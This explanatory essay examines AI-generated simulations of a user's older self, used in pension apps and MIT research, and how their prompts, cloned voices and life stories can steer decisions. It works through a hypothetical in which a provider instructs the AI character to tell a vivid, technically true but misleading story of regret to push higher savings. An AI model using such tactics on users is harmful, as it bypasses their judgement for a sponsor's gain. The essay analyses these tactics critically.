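# When AI-generated simulations of a user's future self become manipulation

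## What an AI simulation of a future self is

An AI future self is a character that an AI system generates and presents to a user as an older version of that user. It may be a chatbot whose profile picture is a photo of the user edited to look older, or a face that talks with the user on something like a video call. University researchers built such characters to help young people think about the long term. Pension companies, whose business depends on long-term thinking, have used simpler versions for about a decade.

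In an invented example, a pension provider's app invites Ana, who is 30, to meet a simulation of herself at 67. She takes a selfie, reads a paragraph aloud so that the software can copy her voice, and answers questions about her work, her family and where she hopes to live. The simulation appears with an aged version of her face and greets her in her own voice. It describes the flat by the sea that she mentioned in her answers, and says it remembers worrying about money at 30 and is glad it started saving more that year. Ana then presses a button below the simulation to raise her contribution from 5 to 8 per cent of her salary. The provider earns a yearly fee on everything in her account.

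Two observers could both have the facts right and still disagree about whether the simulation helps Ana or manipulates her. One calls it help because Ana has meant to save more for years and, like most people, finds it hard to imagine being 67, so the simulation gives some weight to something she already cares about. The other calls it manipulation because nobody knows what Ana's life will be like at 67, the woman on the screen has no memories, and a company that profits from a larger balance decided what the simulation would talk about.

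All the parts of Ana's session already exist. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest real counterpart, a field trial run in Mexico in August 2018 on all 48,853 clients of one pension fund who used a savings app provided by the government regulator. Half of them were invited to take a selfie, and software aged the face by about 20 years. Under the picture was a question about how much the client wanted to save so that this person would live well. That month, 1.7 per cent of the invited clients made a one-time contribution, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who received ordinary reminders. The Spanish bank BBVA used personalised videos in which an actor, speaking as the viewer's future self, thanks the viewer for having saved. Idomoo's *Personalized Pension Video Campaign Shows Savers Their 'Future Self'* credits the campaign with a 78 per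 cent rise in long-term savings, but Idomoo sells the videos, and the figure covers a wider marketing campaign that included them. Ana's cloned voice and unscripted conversation come from experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### The terms

Future self-continuity is how connected and similar a person feels to their future self, and how clearly and positively they picture that self. Psychologists measure it with short questionnaires. In *Looking Back From the Future*, Ganschow, Cornet and colleagues (2021) showed students seven pairs of circles, each pair overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best matched their present self and their self in ten years. They also asked, in a separate question, how much the students liked that future self. To measure vividness, which is how clearly and concretely a person can picture their future self or a future event,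 they had the students rate their agreement with sentences such as "I find it easy to describe myself 10 years from now." Age progression software alters a photograph to show how a face might look when older.

Autonomy means governing one's life by values and reasons one accepts as one's own. A person can feel free without being autonomous. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that users of a slanted system might experience their decisions as autonomous while the system steers them towards a predetermined outcome.

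To persuade someone is to give her reasons and let her weigh them. To coerce her is to force her, or to threaten her with something bad enough that she has no real option to refuse. Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion and that wrongs the person influenced, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Nobody coerces Ana, since she can close the app whenever she likes. The dispute is over whether the older woman persuades or manipulates her.

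"Manipulation" also has a neutral meaning, which can confuse readers of the research. In experimental psychology, it means any deliberate change to the thing under study. Ellison reports in *Making friends with your past and future selves* that scientists have spent more than a decade looking for ways to "manipulate self-continuity" so that people behave more prudently, and the word implies no wrongdoing there. It would sound more like an accusation if the same sentence were about a pension provider.

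### From letters to talking avatars

The technique began with pen and paper. Psychologists suspected that people neglect their later years partly because they see their future self as a stranger, so they looked for ways to make that self more familiar. In letter exercises, people wrote to their future self, or wrote back to the present as that self. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work and cites a study in which students who also wrote the reply gained more future self-continuity than students who wrote only the first letter. Letters cost little, but they depend on the writer's imagination, which takes effort and varies a good deal from person to person.

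Age progression removed some of that effort by supplying the face. Hal Hershfield and colleagues made the method well known with experiments published in 2011, some of them in virtual reality. Companies copied it. My Money Blog's *Would meeting your future self make you save more* describes Face Retirement, a tool from the American broker Merrill Edge that aged a webcam picture in ten-year steps, in the blogger's case from 47 to 107. Virtual reality also let people play their older selves. Ganschow and colleagues adapted a psychotherapy exercise in which a client talks to an empty chair, then moves to that chair and answers. Their participants asked questions as themselves, pressed a button, and replied from the opposite seat as the self of ten years later, who had achieved a goal they had chosen.

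In 2024, Pataranutaporn and colleagues introduced Future You, a chatbot that lets users talk with a simulation of their future self. Users aged 18 to 30 first answer questions about their past and the life they want at 60. A large language model turns their answers into a "future memory", an invented first-person life story that the simulated self draws on in conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user hopes to teach biology in Boston, and the simulated 60-year-old recalls a struggling pupil who finally passed the class. The conversation is typed and appears next to an aged portrait of the user.

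Simulations with voices and animated faces followed in 2025. Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared a text version with one that spoke in a clone of the user's voice and one that also had an animated face. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used the animated version for a new purpose, generating a separate older self for each option in a decision the user had not yet made. Their avatars opened with the scripted line "Hi, I'm you from 30 years in the future."

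As these methods became more realistic, they also left users less to imagine. The writer of a letter composes every word. Software that ages a photograph supplies the face, but the viewer still has to imagine what that person thinks. A chatbot supplies the opinions, regrets and anecdotes too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues present this as making the exercise more accessible, since users no longer have to construct the image and story of their future self alone. For people with weak imaginations or no headset, it surely does. But whoever imagines the future self for users also decides what it is like. Albrecht and colleagues count "narrative authorship" among the ethical problems of these systems for much the same reason.

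### Who uses it, and for what

Retirement saving has drawn the most commercial interest. In *Take a look in the pension mirror*, Cochran, a retirement specialist at the British provider Scottish Widows, recalls a photo booth that the company took to workplaces. Employees entered what they were saving and the income they wanted in retirement, and the booth printed a picture of how they would look when they could afford to stop work. Someone saving little would presumably get an older face. The company later released a phone version called "Meet Your Future Self". Its newer Pension Mirror estimates the user's current age and shows the average pension savings at that age instead of an aged portrait. Cochran says the aim was to interest workplace customers in their pensions and get them to download the company's app. REBA (2025) describes software elsewhere in the industry that generates videos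 on demand, each showing the viewer's projected pension and suggesting an action. Once the viewer has taken that action, the next video suggests a different one.

A simulation's sponsor is the party that runs or pays for it and may gain from the user's choice. Outside finance, the sponsors are mostly universities. On health, Ganschow and colleagues cite a letter-writing study whose participants were 1.4 times more likely to exercise on a given day. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) treats AI portrayals of a person's future or ideal self as nudges that work through identity. The Future You chatbot is meant to reduce anxiety and improve well-being and long-term thinking. First-year university students have tried a smartphone app that ages a selfie by about ten years and turns it into an avatar. Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues offer Possible You, a career-choice system intended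 especially for people with little access to mentors.

In one virtual-reality study in the review by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, convicted offenders discussed their way of life with an aged version of themselves, switching between the two points of view. A week later, they were drinking and overspending less. In a study by Ganschow and colleagues, high-school students received a daily message from a social media account showing their own aged face. These students pictured their future selves somewhat more vividly and reported less delinquency.

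The newest and most open-ended use is for life choices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to describe a decision they were unsure about, and most answers concerned education, careers or moving away. Unlike whether to save more, a choice between law school and medical school has no answer that nearly every adviser would endorse, so it is harder to say what a good influence on it would be.

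Research tools have sponsors too. MIT Media Lab's *Future You* page reports more than 60,000 users in 190 countries and acknowledges support from KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank. Several KBTG staff are on the project team. Nothing in the published work suggests that the characters favour a bank's products. The page describes the AI as "a mirror rather than a counselor", which leaves users to find their own insights. That description fits the project's aim better than its software, because the prompt printed in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' paper tells the language model that the simulated 60-year-old can "give definitive advice and life lessons".

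### Whose judgement?

The case for showing Ana her older self starts from how poorly people plan for retirement without it. Goldstein's *Enhancing Retirement Planning with AI-Based Tools* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that people neglect their future selves through false beliefs or a failure of imagination. The resulting shortfall can be large. Robalino and colleagues note that compulsory contributions in Mexico, at 6.5 per cent of salary, will give workers a pension below 30 per cent of their former pay, compared with the usual benchmark of 75 per cent. They also note that more than 99.5 per cent of account holders add nothing in a given year. Many of them have no money to spare. For those who do, leaving the future abstract favours spending now, because this month's pleasures are already vivid. On this view, a simulation corrects a bias that Ana would be glad to lose.

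The correction, however, works through a person's own face, voice and values, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue makes influence especially hard to detect or resist. They imagine a careers service that partners with certain employers and shows its users the most vivid future selves in those employers' jobs. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More* describes a case closer to Ana's, a future self programmed to promote specific investments. Even when the sponsor is honest, the simulation may be inaccurate. In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the social psychologist Anne Wilson says that a chatbot could help people envision attainable goals or feed fantasies they will never attain.

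Ana's session has this problem because she meets only one older self, the one who saved. She doesn't meet one who kept the money at 30, put it towards a home and was content with a smaller pension. This is single-sided presentation, which shows only the future that follows from one of the user's options. Balanced presentation would show a future for each option she is weighing. The older self she meets may be right about what Ana should do, but the provider chose to show Ana only one future, so she has nothing to compare it with.

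Vivid, personalised projection can help people act on their own values, or it can replace their judgement with a sponsor's. One could use three tests to decide which it does. Under the consent test, the influence is legitimate if Ana agreed to it and understood what she was agreeing to. Under the transparency test, she must be able to see that the simulation is meant to change her mind, how it does so and who stands to gain. Under the outcomes test, she must end up better off by her own values. The tests can give different results, since Ana might gladly agree to meet a future self, never learn about the provider's fee, and still be grateful at 67.

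## How an AI future self is built and where it can be steered

Ana's pension provider chose which older woman she would meet, and it could do so at several points in the software, most of which she couldn't see. The two talking systems from 2025 show where those points are. Albrecht and colleagues give each user one older self, who has lived the life the user hopes for, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues give one for each option. In both systems, the user fills in a questionnaire, software ages and animates a photograph, another program copies the user's voice, and a language model writes a life story and then uses it in live conversation.

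### From questionnaire to conversation

In the life-path system of Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the user first types in two options for a decision that they face in the coming year and feel unsure about. They say which option they are leaning towards, then describe the career, family life, finances and daily routine they would like in 30 years. Albrecht and colleagues also ask about turning points, proud moments and low points in the user's past, with questions adapted from a standard life-story interview. The questions about the future are mainly about what the user wants, so the language model gets no information about debts or a family illness unless the user happens to mention them.

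Someone also chooses which futures the user sees. In the life-path system the user names the options, though in one version the model adds a third based on the user's answers. A person torn between medicine and engineering who mentions a love of teaching might meet a future self who is a professor of bioengineering. *Possible You*, by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, shows six careers, three named by the user and three inferred by the system. Its sample user, aged 18, asks about being an astronaut, a game designer or a travel writer, and the system adds chef, urban planner and science educator. Ana's provider had already settled on saving more, so she named no options.

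To make the face, Google's image model Nano Banana adds 30 years to a selfie, and an animation program called LivePortrait turns the result into two videos, one of the person listening and one of the person talking. The software switches between them as the conversation goes back and forth. Some of Albrecht and colleagues' participants complained of lag and of lips out of sync with the words. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also match the clothes and setting to the option, so a future doctor wears a lab coat in a clinic. A selfie shows very little about what Ana's health will be at 67, so the same picture could yield a fit woman or a frail one, depending on a designer's choice or the image model's default behaviour.

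To create the voice, the user reads a standard paragraph aloud, and the commercial service ElevenLabs copies the user's timbre, rhythm and pitch. The main choice is whether to use the user's own voice. Ana's pension provider could have had a narrator explain her options, but it chose to present the case for saving more in a voice she recognizes as her own, using words she never said.

The language model then writes the future memory. In the life-path system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the questionnaire and the chosen option and writes an autobiography with three kinds of content. The first is achievements, such as promotions, publications and financial security. The second is how daily life feels, such as having coffee on the porch with a partner. The third is what the person believes their life has been for, such as the students they taught. The paper calls these evaluative, affective and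 eudaimonic vividness. Stock phrases tie the story to the user. For instance, the future self recalls wondering, at the user's present age, whether this was the right choice.

The instructions largely determine how well the future self's life turned out. The 2024 prompt that Pataranutaporn and colleagues printed introduces the user as "successful" in the hoped-for career. It also presents the home and daily routine the user wished for as current facts about a 60-year-old. The template takes its low point from the user's real past and has no slot for one in the 30 years ahead. In Possible You, the sample user's older self recalls studying aerospace engineering, being selected as an astronaut and walking in space. That outcome is unlikely even for people who apply, since NASA chose 10 astronaut candidates from more than 8,000 applicants in 2025.

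Omissions can also be unintentional. Albrecht and colleagues have the model write a fragment for each theme in parallel, then join the fragments. This is quick, but a fragment about work may leave out how work hurt the family, because family is the subject of another fragment.

The conversation in the life-path system begins with a scripted greeting. The avatar then offers to talk about the path it took and how things turned out, and asks what the user would like to know. Users talk for at least seven minutes and can ask about regrets or ask for advice. If they stay silent for 20 seconds, the avatar reassures them that big decisions can feel overwhelming. The model answers from the future memory where it can and makes up the rest. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter who tried the 2024 chatbot heard about a mostly cheerful and generic life until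 he asked about regrets. The chatbot then told him that he had neglected his mother to finish his first book, and that she had died unexpectedly before it came out. The MIT team probably didn't intend that answer. In the same article, Pataranutaporn defends the system by saying it offers a possibility, not a prophecy. That is true, but it may not comfort someone who has just heard such a story about his mother.

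The character's recommendations depend on the instructions too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think designers should present avatars as partners in reflection rather than advisers, but a sponsor could add one line telling the model to suggest 8 per cent whenever Ana asks what she should do. The choice of model also matters. Albrecht and colleagues compared four language models in conversations with five simulated users, and had another model score the results on scales that included trust and persuasion. Claude 4 scored highest. A team that selects a model for persuasiveness is choosing how persuasive the character will be, whatever it recommends. When users complain that their future self doesn't seem like them, MIT Media Lab explains that the answers depend largely on the underlying model and the survey. Users control only the survey, and the lab advises them to fill it in with more detail.

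### When every option turns out well

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had the model portray the best realistic version of each option, with each leading to a good life. This was reasonable, because the system can't determine which option is better, and a gloomy story about one would push the user towards the other. They did not study how people react to bad news from a simulation with their own aged face.

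The difficulty is that options differ in how likely they are to work out as well as in what success would be like. One of their participants was choosing between medical school and becoming a full-time currency trader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person would rate life as a doctor 7 out of 10 if the training goes well and 5 if it doesn't, and that it goes well nine times in ten. Life as a successful trader would rate 9 and life as a failed one 3, and only one trader in ten succeeds. Weighting each rating by its chance gives:

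- medicine: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8
- trading: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6

A user who talks to the best version of each life compares 7 with 9, and trading looks better. The two stories would be equally warm and detailed, and the user would not realise that one of them was unlikely. Treating the options alike in this way favours whichever has the most attractive success, however rare that success is.

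Showing only a good outcome for each option can still help with some decisions. Someone choosing between two jobs with similar prospects may mainly want to know which life they would prefer, and seeing two good outcomes helps with that. It could also help a user who can picture failing as an artist in great detail but has never pictured succeeding. But a system that accepts any decision a user types in will be used for many decisions where the user mainly needs to know the odds. Adding a version of each option that went badly, or stating how often people succeed at it, would bring the odds back into the comparison.

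### What the system cannot know

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that language models generate plausible scenarios and cannot predict actual outcomes. More data may not solve this. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, a 2020 paper by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, reports a related test called the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the main carer had lost a job. On a scale where 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 meant a perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four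 outcomes, only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

Later research has done more to explain that result than to overturn it. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had more success in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), where a model using Danish national records beat earlier methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within about four years. That is one yes-or-no question over a short period, and the model had detailed records of each person's health, work and income.

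Ana's app has to predict 37 years of her life from a page of answers. Far better language models would help only a little, because the illness or redundancy that might shape her sixties hasn't happened yet. Groups are much easier to predict. A provider can estimate reasonably well how many of its 30-year-old customers will reach 67, and roughly what range of savings they will have, but it can't tell whether Ana will be among them or how much she will have saved.

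She may also want different things by then. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite research on the "end-of-history illusion", people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change, and hope that meeting an older self will help correct it. But their method may work against this because it builds the 60-year-old character from a 25-year-old's values. Users noticed that the character's beliefs matched their own.

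Where the questionnaire leaves a gap, the model fills it with whatever is typical in its training text, which may be a stereotype. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Marked Personas* (2023) by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of various races and genders. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. Two users with the same grades and hopes could therefore be shown quite different futures because of their names or photographs, and each would see only their own. Simulated futures may also be too alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that short stories written with AI-generated ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. Both studies used older models, and neither concerned future selves. The paper on Possible You recommends regular checks on whether the system links certain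 careers with certain genders, races or social backgrounds, but it does not report such a check.

### The word "twin"

Both 2025 papers call their characters "digital twins". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to that label for any language model that imitates a particular person. Engineers use the term for a computer model that is continuously updated with measurements from a physical machine. By this definition, a car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors is a digital twin, but a static three-dimensional model of the car is not, however exact.

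Annoni and colleagues consider what "twin" could mean when applied to a person. On the least demanding reading, a twin only has to produce answers that sound like the person's. They argue that current systems fail even this, and cite an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a model on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked readers to pick his real answer out of five. A stricter reading requires the system to have the person's memories and to act as one consistent agent at work, at home and among friends. They say personal data is not enough for that because it misses most of what people think and feel. The strictest reading requires inner experience like the person's, which they think current models almost certainly lack.

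The Dennett experiment is weaker support than Annoni and colleagues suggest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues reported that the experts beat chance but did substantially worse than expected, and the model was GPT-3, which is very old. Imitations of living people may soon pass a test like that, if they haven't already. But the objection is stronger for future selves than Annoni and colleagues suggest, because there is nobody to compare the imitation with. Ana at 67 has written nothing and holds no opinions yet, and no sensor can measure her, so for 37 years nobody can check the likeness that the word "twin" implies.

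The label may do harm even though Poonsiriwong and colleagues insist that their avatars are simulations and not prophecies, because a product's name reaches more people than its caveats do. Annoni and colleagues discuss calling such systems "role-playing systems" or "linguistic pattern engines", without settling on either, and want research on how users respond to different labels. "Role-playing" seems the better fit for Ana's session because it would at least prompt her to wonder who wrote the role the AI is playing.

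### The pension case with two sets of instructions

Suppose Ana earns £30,000 and her pay rises with inflation. She rents her home, worries about money and hopes to live by the sea. If she pays in *c* each year for 37 years and her savings grow at an annual rate *r* after inflation and fees, her pot at 67 will be *c* × ((1 + *r*)³⁷ − 1) / *r*. The table applies this formula to her two options in today's money. The chances are invented, and the figures ignore tax and employer contributions.

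| Growth per year | Rough chance | Pot if she saves 5% | Pot if she saves 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 4 | £67,000 | £107,000 |
| 3% | 1 in 2 | £99,000 | £159,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 4 | £152,000 | £244,000 |

In one version of the session, the provider instructs the model to cover both options, give the chances and mention what the extra saving would cost. The character tells Ana that she will most likely have about £99,000 if she stays at 5 per cent and about £159,000 if she moves to 8, and that poor growth could leave her with much less. It adds that the increase would take £75 a month out of her pay, and that it can't predict from the figures whether she will need that money more at 30, perhaps for a deposit on a flat. This is useful, but people recalling their own lives don't normally give the odds that events happened. The character has to keep interrupting its story to be candid about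 the uncertainty, which may be one reason designers are drawn to a single confident biography.

In the other version, the provider uses the same answers and table, but tells the model to speak as an Ana who stayed at 5 per cent and regrets it. This Ana says that markets were poor and her pot came to £67,000. She still rents, lives alone, and pays someone to help with the shopping because of her hip. She never got to the sea, and she remembers closing this app when she was 30.

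Every sentence is plausible, and plenty of real pensioners could say several of them, but each added detail makes the story less likely to come true while making it easier to picture. Suppose the chance of poor growth is 1 in 4, of still renting 1 in 3, of living alone 1 in 3, and of needing paid help 1 in 5. If these were independent, the chance of all four together would be 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 1 in 180. They tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but it could never exceed 1 in 5, the chance of the least likely part.

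The story also misleads about causes. With the same bad luck and an 8 per cent contribution, Ana would have £107,000. If she drew 4 per cent of her pot each year, the extra £40,000 would give her about £130 a month. That would help, but she would still be renting and living alone with a bad hip. The character blames all of this on a decision that accounts for only part of it. A fact-checker would find no false line in the story, and a notice saying that this is only one possible future would also be accurate. The cheerful woman in the seaside flat from Ana's original session has the same fault, since saving an extra £75 a month would not by itself have bought the flat.

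### Who has an interest in the instructions

KBTG, Kasikornbank's technology arm, supports the MIT research and helps carry it out. Both 2025 papers list two co-authors from its KASIKORN Labs, and the 2024 paper lists four. According to MIT Media Lab's *KBTG Techtopia*, KBTG has been a member of the lab's research consortium since 2022. In its press release, KBTG (2022) said it joined for research for "next-generation financial services". MIT Media Lab describes Future You as an initiative that both organisations developed. KBTG has since announced that it is a founding sponsor of the lab's Advancing Humans with AI programme, and lists Future You among the projects that interest it. A bank stands to gain when people save more, so KBTG's involvement is relevant to research on tools that could encourage saving.

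Employers are interested too. MIT Media Lab's *What Would You Tell Your Future Self?* describes how 113 Spring, a wellness business in New York, tried the platform with retail staff for new employee induction, career guidance and long-term career growth. Staff may well find it helpful to talk about their ambitions at work. But employers usually want new recruits to picture themselves staying, and one line in the AI's instructions could determine whether the simulated older self had stayed with the company or left for a better job.

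## Why an older version of oneself can change a decision

A sponsor's instructions matter only if the character can change what the user does. Some ways of doing so leave more room for the user's judgement than others. An influence works through Ana's reasons when it gives her something that bears on whether to save more, such as a fact about pensions or a clearer idea of what the money would be for. It bypasses her reasons when it would change her decision just as much whether or not saving more was a good idea. Psychologists have measured both kinds of influence, though mostly in experiments without an AI future self.

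### Making a distant reward count

People usually value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula for it, which James Mazur proposed in 1987 after experiments with pigeons, is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the reward is worth to the person now. The number k measures how steeply that person discounts, so a higher k means more impatience.

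Suppose Ana is deciding whether to put an extra £75 into her pension this month. If it grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation and fees, it will be worth about £224 when she is 67. With two invented values of k, measured per year, the £224 is worth this much to her today:

- k = 0.04: 224 / (1 + 0.04 × 37) = £90
- k = 0.10: 224 / (1 + 0.10 × 37) = £48

She saves the £75 in the first case and spends it in the second, though the facts about her pension are the same in both. She switches from spending to saving once k falls below about 0.054, so a simulation could change her decision without telling her anything new about pensions.

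Imagining the future seems to make people more patient. *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2021) combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles, covering 3,882 people. In a typical experiment, some participants imagined specific events in their own future while others did a different task. All of them then chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, or made a choice about food, alcohol or smoking. The average effect was 0.44 of a standard deviation (g = 0.44), which means the average person who had imagined the future chose more patiently than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

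The true effect may be smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. One correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.30, although Rösch and colleagues used several methods, which gave conflicting results about whether any bias remained. The effect was larger when the imagined event was positive (0.52) than when it was neutral (0.18), and the few negative events had no reliable effect. On that evidence, the cheerful woman in the seaside flat should move Ana more than the lonely one with the bad hip. The effect was also larger when people imagined what the delayed reward itself would bring (0.71) than when they imagined any future event they liked (0.39). An AI future self that describes life on a bigger pension has the user imagine what the reward would bring.

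About a third of the articles measured how vividly people imagined the future, and in those, more vivid imagining also went with larger effects. Rösch and colleagues suggest three explanations. A vivid event produces stronger feelings, which means a larger A in the formula. It seems closer in time, which means a smaller D. It also seems more likely to happen, which the formula doesn't account for.

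These explanations have different implications for Ana. If she has never thought about what a comfortable retirement would be like, feeling some of its appeal tells her something relevant, though people tend to overestimate how strong and lasting their future pleasures will be. But if a description makes her think she is more likely to have the flat by the sea, she is mistaken, because describing a flat doesn't make it more affordable. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter showed how useful that mistake could be to a seller. They told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 per cent of the second.

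Patience isn't always wise either. Rösch and colleagues point out that a small, certain reward can be better than a large one that may never arrive. They also cite research in which people who merely fantasised about success then worked less hard for it. This loss of effort matters little when Ana only has to press a button, but a good deal for someone deciding whether to start six years of medical training.

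### Caring about a stranger

Ana might also neglect her later years because her 67-year-old self feels like someone else. On this view she is ungenerous more than impatient, and she would save more if she cared more about the older self who will spend the money. Questionnaires on future self-continuity usually treat feeling connected to one's future self and feeling similar to it as nearly the same thing.

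Feeling connected to a future self and feeling similar to it may have opposite effects on whether people act on their intentions. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* (Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues, 2024) reports on 90 male students who did the team's empty-chair exercise, playing both themselves and a successful version of themselves ten years later. Each student then picked something to start doing that week. A week later, 73 per cent said they had started and meant to continue, whereas earlier research suggests that only about half of such intentions lead to action. Each one-unit rise in feeling connected after the exercise was associated with 2.2 times the odds of following through, and each one-unit rise in feeling similar with 0.46 times the odds.

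Ganschow and colleagues had expected both to help. They suggest that people act when they care about the future self and also see a gap between that person and themselves. A student who already feels much like a successful lawyer may see less need to open the textbook. The study needs repeating because it was small and relied on the students' own reports. It also didn't randomly assign students to feel connected or similar, so something else about them could explain the pattern. The 73 per cent is hard to interpret because the study had no group that skipped the exercise.

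Designers can directly increase similarity by copying the user's face, voice and current opinions, but if this result holds, similarity may be the wrong half of future self-continuity to strengthen. In the same study, students who saw their own aged face in a headset were no more likely to follow through than students who used two ordinary chairs.

Of the ways a simulation might influence Ana, making her feel more connected to her future self most plausibly works through her reasons. She will almost certainly have needs at 67, and if she ignores them because she can't picture the person who will have them, caring more corrects a mistake. Derek Parfit's explanation of this neglect supports the case for simulations, but he would not have called all of it a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that it needn't be irrational to care somewhat less about a later self to whom one will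 be only weakly connected. Few people who put off saving, however, have reasoned their way to that view.

Once Ana cares about the woman on the screen, she has some motive to give that woman what she asks for, but the provider decided what the woman would ask for. A real 67-year-old Ana might have preferred that her younger self spend the money on a year abroad.

### A familiar face and voice

The clearest evidence of influence that bypasses reasons comes from a trust game. Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Digital Lyrebirds* (2024), gave each participant $1.25 to keep or hand to a partner. A partner who received the money could keep all the proceeds or roll a die that gave the participant a five in six chance of $3.50. Before deciding, each participant heard a message from the partner asking for the money. Half the participants heard it in a clone of their own voice, made from a phone recording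 of them reading the consent statement.

People who heard their own voice were more likely to hand over the money, even though the voice was no evidence that the partner would play fair. The researchers also told half the participants that their partner was an AI, and found no sign that this weakened the effect. Eyal Zamir, a law professor who reviewed the study for Jotwell, points out that the researchers did not disclose that the bot was imitating the listener. That disclosure might have made a difference, and Ana does know whose voice she is hearing.

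Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, asked 93 Germans to each rate recordings of about 100 strangers. Participants tended to find a voice more likable and trustworthy the more it resembled their own. The correlation was weak, typically about 0.15, but it was stronger among the most similar voices, and a clone of the listener's own voice is more similar than any stranger's could be.

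Many people dislike hearing themselves on a recording, a reaction that *InnerSelf* (2025) calls "voice confrontation". In the fitness experiments in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, cloned voices gave no reliable benefit over a week of daily exercise, and many participants found the clips funny or distracting. Videos that put the participant's own face on a fitter person's body helped with crunches but not with wall-sits. In a four-week follow-up, people who watched the videos stayed ahead of those who didn't, but their rate of improvement slowed after about two weeks. Only 15 of the 31 people who began the follow-up finished it. With groups this small the results are rough, but they suggest that some of the effect is novelty, which may not matter to a provider that only needs the user to press a button once.

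Advertising research comes closer to Ana's situation. In three experiments by Ahn and Bailenson (2011), people liked a brand more when an advertisement showed them endorsing it than when it showed a stranger doing so. In the online version, they were also more inclined to buy it. In a related test, participants saw their own heads pasted onto people in billboards for invented brands. Mind Hacks' *Advertising through avatar-manipulation* (2012) quotes Bailenson as saying that people came to prefer the brand "even though it was obvious" that someone had added their faces, so knowing that an image is fake evidently doesn't cancel its effect.

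The same holds for computer-generated figures that nobody would mistake for a person. *The effect of identity-related interventions on physical activity- and smoking-related identities*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 73 people watched avatars in virtual reality. Those who saw an avatar of themselves running reported more exercise the next day than those who saw a generic runner. But *Influence of Being Embodied in an Obese Virtual Body on Shopping Behavior* found no change in what people bought in a virtual supermarket when they were given an obese virtual body.

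Likeness can sometimes give the user relevant information. In *AI Twin* (2026), language learners heard improved versions of their own sentences in a voice like theirs. One said it made fluency feel within reach, but also that the gap made them "a bit timid". Knowing whether a goal is within reach helps a person decide whether to pursue it. An aged selfie similarly reminds Ana that she will grow old, which is easy to forget. But the simulation also uses her face and voice to recommend 8 per cent over 5, and neither has any bearing on which is better.

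### A witness to a life nobody has lived

People are right to listen to someone who has already been through what they are considering. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some women saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, although most women expected the profile to be more useful.

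An AI future self speaks as that kind of witness, although nobody has lived the life it describes and the character wants nothing. It says "I remember" rather than "many people find", and it appears to have lived that life and to want exactly what Ana wants, a combination no adviser could offer. Gilbert's result gives Ana a reason to consult a real 67-year-old who saved 8 per cent and another who saved 5, but no reason to believe the character.

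Ana knows all this if she thinks about it, since she made the character herself ten minutes earlier, but knowing it may not protect her much. In a study published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example about how dangerous such patients are. Telling readers that the story was fiction didn't reduce its effect. A story about one's own life, in one's own voice, would presumably be at least as absorbing.

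The character's authority could also do some good. A person who ignores every pension leaflet might listen to this message, and if it is accurate, she ends up better informed. The provider could test how much the pretence adds by giving half its customers the same words from an ordinary narrator. If both groups saved the same amount, the provider could drop the pretence without reducing savings. If customers who heard the older self saved more, the difference would come from presenting the message as testimony from the future, which nobody can give.

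### Remembering what never happened

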